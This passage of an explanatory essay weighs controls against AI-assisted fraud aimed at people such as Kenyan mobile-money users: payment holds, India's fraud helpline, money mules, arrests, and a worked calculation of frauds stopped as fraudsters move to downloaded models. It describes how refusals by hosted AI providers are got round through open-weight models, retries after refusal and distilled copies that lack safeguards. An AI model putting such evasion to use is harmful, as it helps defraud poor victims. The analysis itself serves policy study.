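When Achieng presses "send", the fraud finally passes through a company that a Kenyan regulator licenses. If the payment service showed her the recipient's registered name, as Suthiwartnarueput suggests, she would see that it was not her brother's. The service could also hold a first transfer to an unknown account for an hour, which would harm an honest sender much less than closing their account. Suppose one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a check catches a quarter of those while holding one honest transfer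 in 1,000. Out of 10 million transfers, it would stop 250 frauds and delay about 10,000 honest payments, or 40 for each fraud stopped.

Blocking payments works when someone acts fast enough. During an INTERPOL operation, authorities in Senegal froze the account to which criminals were trying to send US$7.9 million from a petroleum company. Ordinary victims rarely get such attention. INTERPOL reports that financial institutions often cannot freeze an account without a court order, which can take weeks or months, while a fraudster needs only minutes to withdraw the money.

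India's national helpline is quicker. It lets banks and payment companies hold money as it moves between accounts. The home ministry told parliament in July 2025 that this had saved about 55 billion rupees since 2021. Reported losses to online fraud were about 228 billion rupees in 2024 alone, so the helpline has saved well under a quarter of what people have lost since 2021. The savings are still substantial, but they depend on victims calling quickly.

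The person at the kiosk is often a *money mule*, who receives stolen money and passes it on for a fee. INTERPOL cites a survey in which 77 per cent of people in Africa who had encountered fraud knew of the practice, but only 12 per cent understood its legal consequences. Recruiters often advertise the work as a job, such as "financial agent", which would appeal to someone living on each day's earnings. Market associations could warn their members about these adverts. Mobile-money agents, many of whom are small traders themselves, can ask for identification before paying out, but they earn commission only if the withdrawal goes ahead.

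### When the model is on the fraudster's own computer

If a fraudster downloads an open-weight model, no provider can refuse their requests or close their account. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, but that gap offers little protection against fraud, because translating a love letter or imitating a worried relative does not take the latest model. Models that people have already downloaded will also keep working however far the leading companies advance.

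Safeguards do not reliably carry over to copied models either. Anthropic accuses several Chinese companies of *distillation*, training their own models on Claude's answers without permission, and says the copies lack its protections against misuse. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial reason to make this claim. The Malian platform also suggests that a company's safeguards have limited reach. When Anthropic closed the consultant's account, Claude's work on the software ended, but the platform kept running because it uses local models.

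Some control remains even then. Someone without a powerful computer may have to rent one from a cloud company or use an app someone else built. An app store can refuse that app, though it may still spread as a file, as the banned loan apps did. Above all, the fraudster still has to reach Achieng and get paid. A phone company or payment service can stop a transaction without knowing which model, if any, wrote the message.

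### One thousand attempted frauds

A rough calculation with invented shares can help compare these controls. Suppose that 1,000 frauds would succeed if no company intervened, that 70 per cent of them use hosted models, and that the providers refuse half of those. The providers would then stop 350 frauds. Of the remaining 650, suppose that 80 per cent, or 520, collect the money by mobile money, and that the payment companies block a quarter of those. That would stop another 130, for a total of 480.

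If *h* is the share that uses hosted models, the total stopped is

1,000 × [0.5*h* + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5*h*)] = 200 + 400*h*

The 0.2 is the share of surviving frauds that payment companies stop, 80 per cent multiplied by a quarter. As fraudsters move to downloaded models, *h* falls:

| Share using hosted models | Stopped by AI providers | Stopped by payment companies | Total stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
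| 70% | 350 | 130 | 480 |
| 50% | 250 | 150 | 400 |
| 30% | 150 | 170 | 320 |
| 10% | 50 | 190 | 240 |
| 0% | 0 | 200 | 200 |

When providers stop fewer frauds, more reach payment companies, which then stop more, but this offsets only a fifth of the drop. To stop 480 frauds when everybody uses downloaded models, payment companies would have to block 60 per cent of fraudulent mobile-money payments instead of 25. That would be difficult without also holding up many more honest transfers.

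The first row also overstates the providers' effect, because it assumes that a fraudster gives up after a refusal. If half of the 350 tried again with a downloaded model, 175 more frauds would reach the payment stage, where companies would block 35. The total stopped would drop from 480 to 340, although no provider had relaxed its rules. Real fraudsters would probably vary, with beginners giving up more easily than organised groups.

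The calculation leaves out warnings from messaging services and people's own suspicion, either of which could stop a fraud regardless of which model produced it. It also measures the number of frauds, not the money lost. A payment company that caught only the largest transfers could prevent most of the losses while blocking few payments, but the poorest victims, who send small sums, would benefit least.

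### Arrests and prosecutions

The man in the rented room has committed a crime regardless of a country's AI rules. Under India's Information Technology Act, for example, cheating by impersonation through a computer carries up to three years in prison. A lack of laws is seldom the main problem in Africa, since 83 per cent of the countries that answered INTERPOL's survey have a dedicated cybercrime law. However, some countries' definitions do not cover making deepfakes.

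Police can find people who misuse AI when they put in the effort. In January 2024 Delhi police arrested a 24-year-old engineer over a video that placed the face of the actor Rashmika Mandanna on another woman's body. He ran a fan page and, police said, wanted more followers. Police searched for more than two months and checked hundreds of social media accounts, which few forces would do if the victim were a market trader. South Korean police arrested 682 people over sexual deepfakes in 2024, 548 of them teenagers.

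Most African police forces have far fewer resources. In INTERPOL's survey, 94 per cent of agencies lacked sufficient tools for examining digital evidence. Only 17 per cent of countries had a cybercrime unit of more than 100 people, and many units have fewer than ten. Cross-border cases are slower still. Police in Côte d'Ivoire arrested four suspects in 2025 over the sextortion of an American teenager three years earlier, and INTERPOL counts this among the first transnational prosecutions of its kind in Africa.

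Two recent joint operations in Africa produced larger numbers, with 574 and 651 arrests and recoveries of US$3 million and US$4.3 million. The total recovered equals about 1.5 per cent of the losses reported across the continent in 2025. INTERPOL does not say how many of those arrested used AI or how many were convicted, so it is too early to judge whether prosecution deters AI misuse in particular.

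Arresting the person who types the messages can also punish a victim. OpenAI found that members of the Cambodian network kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and translated conversations that mentioned detention and escape attempts. Criminal groups in the region lure people with offers of ordinary jobs and then force them to run scams. Chatbot records could help investigators distinguish trapped workers from the manager who set the fines, if the AI company keeps those records and the police have a lawful way to request them.
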